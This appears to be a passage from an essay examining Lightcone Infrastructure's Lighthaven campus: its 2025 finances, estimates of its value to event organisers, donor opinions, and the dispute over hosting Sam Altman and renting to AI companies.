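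Even without these problems, karma would be a poor measure of research value. It measures readers' approval, and a funny post about life in Berkeley can easily outscore a technical argument that only a few dozen people can follow. A commenter on *Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective* found that some of their best-received comments had taken days and others minutes, although more effort tended to help overall.

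The evidence that Inkhaven increased the amount of writing on LessWrong is much better. Posts rose by 57 percent, from 477 to 749, and words by about 45 percent, from 1.0 million to 1.46 million. That is roughly 1,700 extra words per extra post, more than three times Inkhaven's 500-word minimum, so the growth didn't come mainly from posts that barely met it. Three people outside the program who imitated it by blogging daily also added to the total.

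It is less clear whether readers wanted so many more posts. One LessWrong user thought the site had become far livelier and its posts more varied than in September. Another had considered unsubscribing from several participants because of their low-quality posts, but still thought a month of intense practice was a good idea and hoped it would improve the participants' later writing.

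## What the campus is worth, and who should be allowed to hire it

Lighthaven nearly paid for itself in 2025, its busiest year so far. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the campus cost about $3.6 million to run and took in about $3.2 million, and donations covered the remaining $400,000. But donors paid much more than that towards the campus during the year, because Lightcone also had to pay the mortgage interest it had deferred from 2024.

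| Lightcone in 2025 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of running Lighthaven, including $1 million of mortgage interest for 2025 | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's program revenue | $3.2 million |
| Shortfall at Lighthaven | $400,000 |
| Mortgage interest for 2024, paid late | $1 million |
| Net cost of LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Total covered by donations | $3.1 million |

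The late interest was a one-off, so $400,000 is the better guide to what the campus needs from donors in a normal year. Even that may be too high, because about $300,000 of the running costs was property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while waiting, and the 2025 shortfall will drop to about $100,000.

Lightcone sets prices case by case. In 2023, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gave a rough price of $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, with better terms for projects Lightcone thought were good for the world. At those rates, a three-day conference for 300 people would have cost $90,000 to $225,000.

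MATS paid about $1.2 million for its five months in 2025, more than a third of the year's revenue. That is $240,000 a month, compared with an average of about $285,000 in the other seven months. Lightcone therefore expects to earn more in the long run without MATS, but it didn't think it could fill the gap properly in 2026 and forecast only $100,000 to $200,000 more revenue than in 2025. If costs stayed the same, donors would still have to give $200,000 to $300,000.

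Lightcone published its 2025 figures in December 2025, so its actual results for 2026 may come out soon. In the accompanying fundraiser, it asked for about $2 million to continue as before. Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone's page on the donation site Every.org showed $1,457,155, just over that minimum. The true total was probably higher, since people could also give in other ways and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had promised to add 12.5 percent.

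### What organisers would pay

Revenue shows what organisers paid for the campus, which may be less than it was worth to them. Lightcone estimates the difference from the way it negotiated prices in 2024 with organisations it already knew:

1. The organiser states its willingness to pay, given its next best option.
2. Lightcone estimates its marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of hosting the event.
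3. They set the price halfway between the two.

On average, organisers were willing to pay about twice the marginal cost. If an event costs Lightcone Infrastructure $100 to host, the organiser would pay up to $200, so the price is $150, midway between the two. The campus is then worth 200/150, or about 1.33, times what the organiser pays. Lightcone applied this ratio to all the event revenue it expected for 2025, about $3.1 million, and got about $4.12 million. This is more than the campus cost, so Lightcone concluded that Lighthaven is worth funding if the organisations that use it are worth funding.

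The conclusion holds even if organisers' willingness to pay is somewhat less than twice the marginal cost. If it is *k* times the marginal cost, the value is 2*k*/(*k* + 1) times revenue. The value has to be about 1.16 times revenue to match $3.6 million of costs, which requires a *k* of only about 1.4.

The ratio may not hold for every event. The organisations in the 2024 negotiations already had a relationship with Lightcone and probably liked the campus more than a typical client would. Lightcone reports only the average, and it applied the 2024 ratio to 2025 revenue.

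MATS's departure could also lower the estimate. If MATS left because its own space was better value, the campus was probably worth little more to it than it paid. Counting MATS's $1.2 million at face value and multiplying the rest by 1.33 gives about $3.7 million, barely more than the campus cost. But MATS may have outgrown the campus, in which case its departure is weak evidence of what it would have paid.

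Organisers also have a reason to understate their willingness to pay, since one who says $180 instead of $200 pays $10 less. Such understatement would make Lightcone's estimate too low, and Lightcone adds that many organisers raised their valuations after their events. But an organiser who badly wants Lighthaven to survive might name a generous figure as a sort of donation.

Marginal costs can also change a lot, so a ratio from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2026. Habryka wrote that in many weeks of 2026, with MATS gone for the summer, a $100,000 booking for a big event might be worth as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation. That implies a hosting cost of about 30 percent of the price, compared with two-thirds in the example above.

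One donor asked why Lightcone shouldn't just use donations to rent a Marriott. Habryka replied that Lighthaven mostly funds itself and that its net cost is about 10 percent of Lightcone's budget, largely for subsidising events that couldn't otherwise happen there. In principle, the estimate accounts for the option of renting a hotel, because organisers are supposed to compare Lighthaven with such alternatives.

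The estimate's biggest limitation is that it measures only how much clients would pay. A longevity program and an alignment conference count equally if each would pay $200,000. If an AI company were willing to pay a fortune to recruit engineers at Lighthaven, the estimate would rise by that amount, even if the recruits made AI more dangerous. Habryka introduced the original calculation as one of several "terrible quantitative estimates" that he had still found useful.

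### What guests and donors think

Guests gave the campus an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 as a venue in late 2024. At LessOnline in 2025 they gave it 9.1, compared with 8.5 for the festival itself. The slightly lower venue score might be due to crowding, since LessOnline was the biggest event Lighthaven had held, or to a different set of guests. The ratings are good evidence that people enjoy being there but weak evidence that they work better there, and the MATS surveys showed little sign that they do.

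Habryka guesses that the campus hosted ten of the year's most important conversations. If he is right, donors' $400,000 comes to $40,000 per conversation. That would be cheap if even one conversation greatly improved an important research project, but some of the people involved would surely have talked to each other anyway.

A commenter on Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraiser credited much of their recent success to a paper that came out of meetings at Lighthaven. They met a co-author there while visiting during a MATS program. Another researcher argued there that they should drop their proposal for a new AI architecture and work instead on an evaluation, a test of what AI systems do. They admitted, though, that the FAR Labs office might have made the paper possible if Lighthaven hadn't existed.

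Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, was much more positive about LessWrong than about the campus. Commenting on the 2024 fundraiser, he said he had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, but that anyone judging Lighthaven's cost-effectiveness should consider its actual and expected revenues as well as its costs. Lighthaven's running costs in 2025 were nine times what it needed from donors, so someone who looked only at costs would require far too much benefit from it.

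Other donors disagreed about whether the campus was the best part of Lightcone or a distraction. One valued it much more than everything else Lightcone does, and wished it were a separate organisation they could give to. Another had donated $100,000 the year before but decided not to give again, partly because they weren't excited about most conferences.

### Sam Altman's visit

From 16 to 19 October 2025, Lighthaven hosted a conference for the progress movement, whose members want to speed up scientific, technological and economic progress. In *Announcing Progress Conference 2025*, the Roots of Progress Institute named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a keynote speaker and predicted more than 300 guests. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman in front of the whole conference. According to the institute's *Reflections on PC25*, they discussed the timing of GPT-6, conspiracy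 theories, and the future of profit margins on food, healthcare and housing. Lightcone rented out the venue but didn't run the event.

About two weeks later, at the start of the first Inkhaven, one of its residents published a list of complaints about Lightcone. Mikhail Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Lighthaven's website says the campus is for events that help people think better and improve humanity's long-term trajectory.
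2. People donated to keep a place like that open, and many of them explicitly don't want AI companies to benefit from it.
3. Lightcone hosted an event with Altman as a speaker. Habryka also said he would let AI companies use the campus to recruit for capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, perhaps at a higher price.
4. These companies are working on something that could kill everyone, so helping them recruit is the opposite of what the website promises.

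Samin concluded that donors had been paying for something closer to an ordinary hotel, which they wouldn't have done if they had known.

Habryka agreed that the claim about recruiting was "technically true", so the second premise is the most doubtful. Samin later said his evidence of unhappy donors came from two people. Habryka said he would be extremely surprised if most donors objected, and told Samin to feel free to survey them. A survey would be much better evidence than either man's impression.

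Habryka had also said publicly in 2024 that he would rent to teams from AI companies for "a fair price (and maybe somewhat more as a tax)", so it is hard to argue that he was hiding the policy. But most donors probably never saw the comment, and those who did could reasonably have expected a fairly small surcharge.

### Habryka's defence

In his reply under Samin's post, Habryka said that whether to rent to an AI company depended entirely on the size of the surcharge. He might charge three or four times the usual cost of hosting the event, or more, which could pay for a large part of Lightcone's operations for many months. At a high enough price, he argued, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so renting to it would be a good idea even for someone who opposes helping AI companies at all.

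A commenter pointed out that a company wouldn't agree to the deal unless it expected to benefit. Habryka's argument therefore works only if the company misjudges what the event is worth. A weaker version is more convincing. Even if both sides gained, the deal would be good on balance if Lightcone did more good with the money than the company did harm with its recruits.

A surcharge of three or four times the cost might not be enough for that. A one-day recruiting event for 50 people would cost $12,500 at the top 2023 rate, or $50,000 at four times that, which would keep Lighthaven running for about five days. A commenter on Lightcone's fundraiser put the pay of a senior engineer or researcher at OpenAI at around $900,000 a year, so an AI company might be willing to spend $50,000 if it helped to hire one. To make small events a bad deal for the company, Lightcone would have to base the surcharge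 on the harm it expected rather than on the cost of hosting.

In December 2025, when Samin repeated his criticism under Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraiser, Habryka said he would probably give Google DeepMind's alignment team a substantial discount and charge Anthropic's alignment team a small surcharge. A capabilities team from OpenAI would pay far more. Samin thought this was a change from 2024, but Habryka insisted that the policy had always been the same. He gave no prices, so an outsider can't easily check his claim.

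None of this explains why Lightcone should have hosted Altman, since OpenAI hadn't hired the campus. Habryka defended hosting him by arguing that a community gets worse at finding the truth if it bans people who disagree with it, and that vetoing organisers' guests would put everyone close to him under great pressure to conform. He thought there were real reasons to exclude Altman, but not enough to justify cutting ties with every organiser who invites him, since many people have good reasons to talk to Altman and he isn't violent or disruptive.

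Readers of Samin's post, which he later renamed *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, disagreed about the visit. A former MATS fellow who had donated to Lightcone approved of it, because people worried about AI might influence Altman a little. Another commenter thought Altman couldn't be trusted in a place where guests assume good faith, and that shunning him would discourage others from doing what he had done at OpenAI. This objection is probably harder for Habryka to answer than Samin's, because it would still apply if every donor had known the policy in advance. But a refusal from one venue would barely punish someone who can speak almost anywhere.

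Samin's own demand had become fairly modest by December. He wanted Lightcone to tell donors where Lighthaven stood between an ordinary business and a nonprofit that would rather leave the campus empty than host a harmful event. He didn't think Lightcone had misled donors when Manifest, the forecasting festival, invited the writer Richard Hanania, because the invitation fitted the image Lightcone already presented. A short public policy with a few example prices would largely meet his demand.

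LessWrong users mostly sided with Habryka. Within about a day, Samin's post had a score of −60 and Habryka's main reply had 56. But Lightcone runs the forum, and Habryka had urged users to downvote the post. Many were also reacting to a separate complaint that Habryka had refused to promise not to use information from Samin against a third party. Habryka said that Samin wanted a promise that went far beyond ordinary confidentiality, and had asked for it only after sharing the information. The most upvoted comment, by the user Liron, criticised Samin for making such personal accusations during a writing sprint.

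Samin later added that he was now banned from Lighthaven, and that event organisers receive a list of banned people with his name on it. He could understand a host keeping someone out of its own events, but thought it strange to keep him out of other people's. He doesn't quote Lightcone's reasons, which may have had more to do with his conduct than his opinions. But if his account is right, Lightcone sometimes overrules outside organisers about who can attend, so it could presumably have kept Altman out.

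The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* advertised the conference's return to Lighthaven for a third year, from 8 to 11 October 2026, with about 400 guests.
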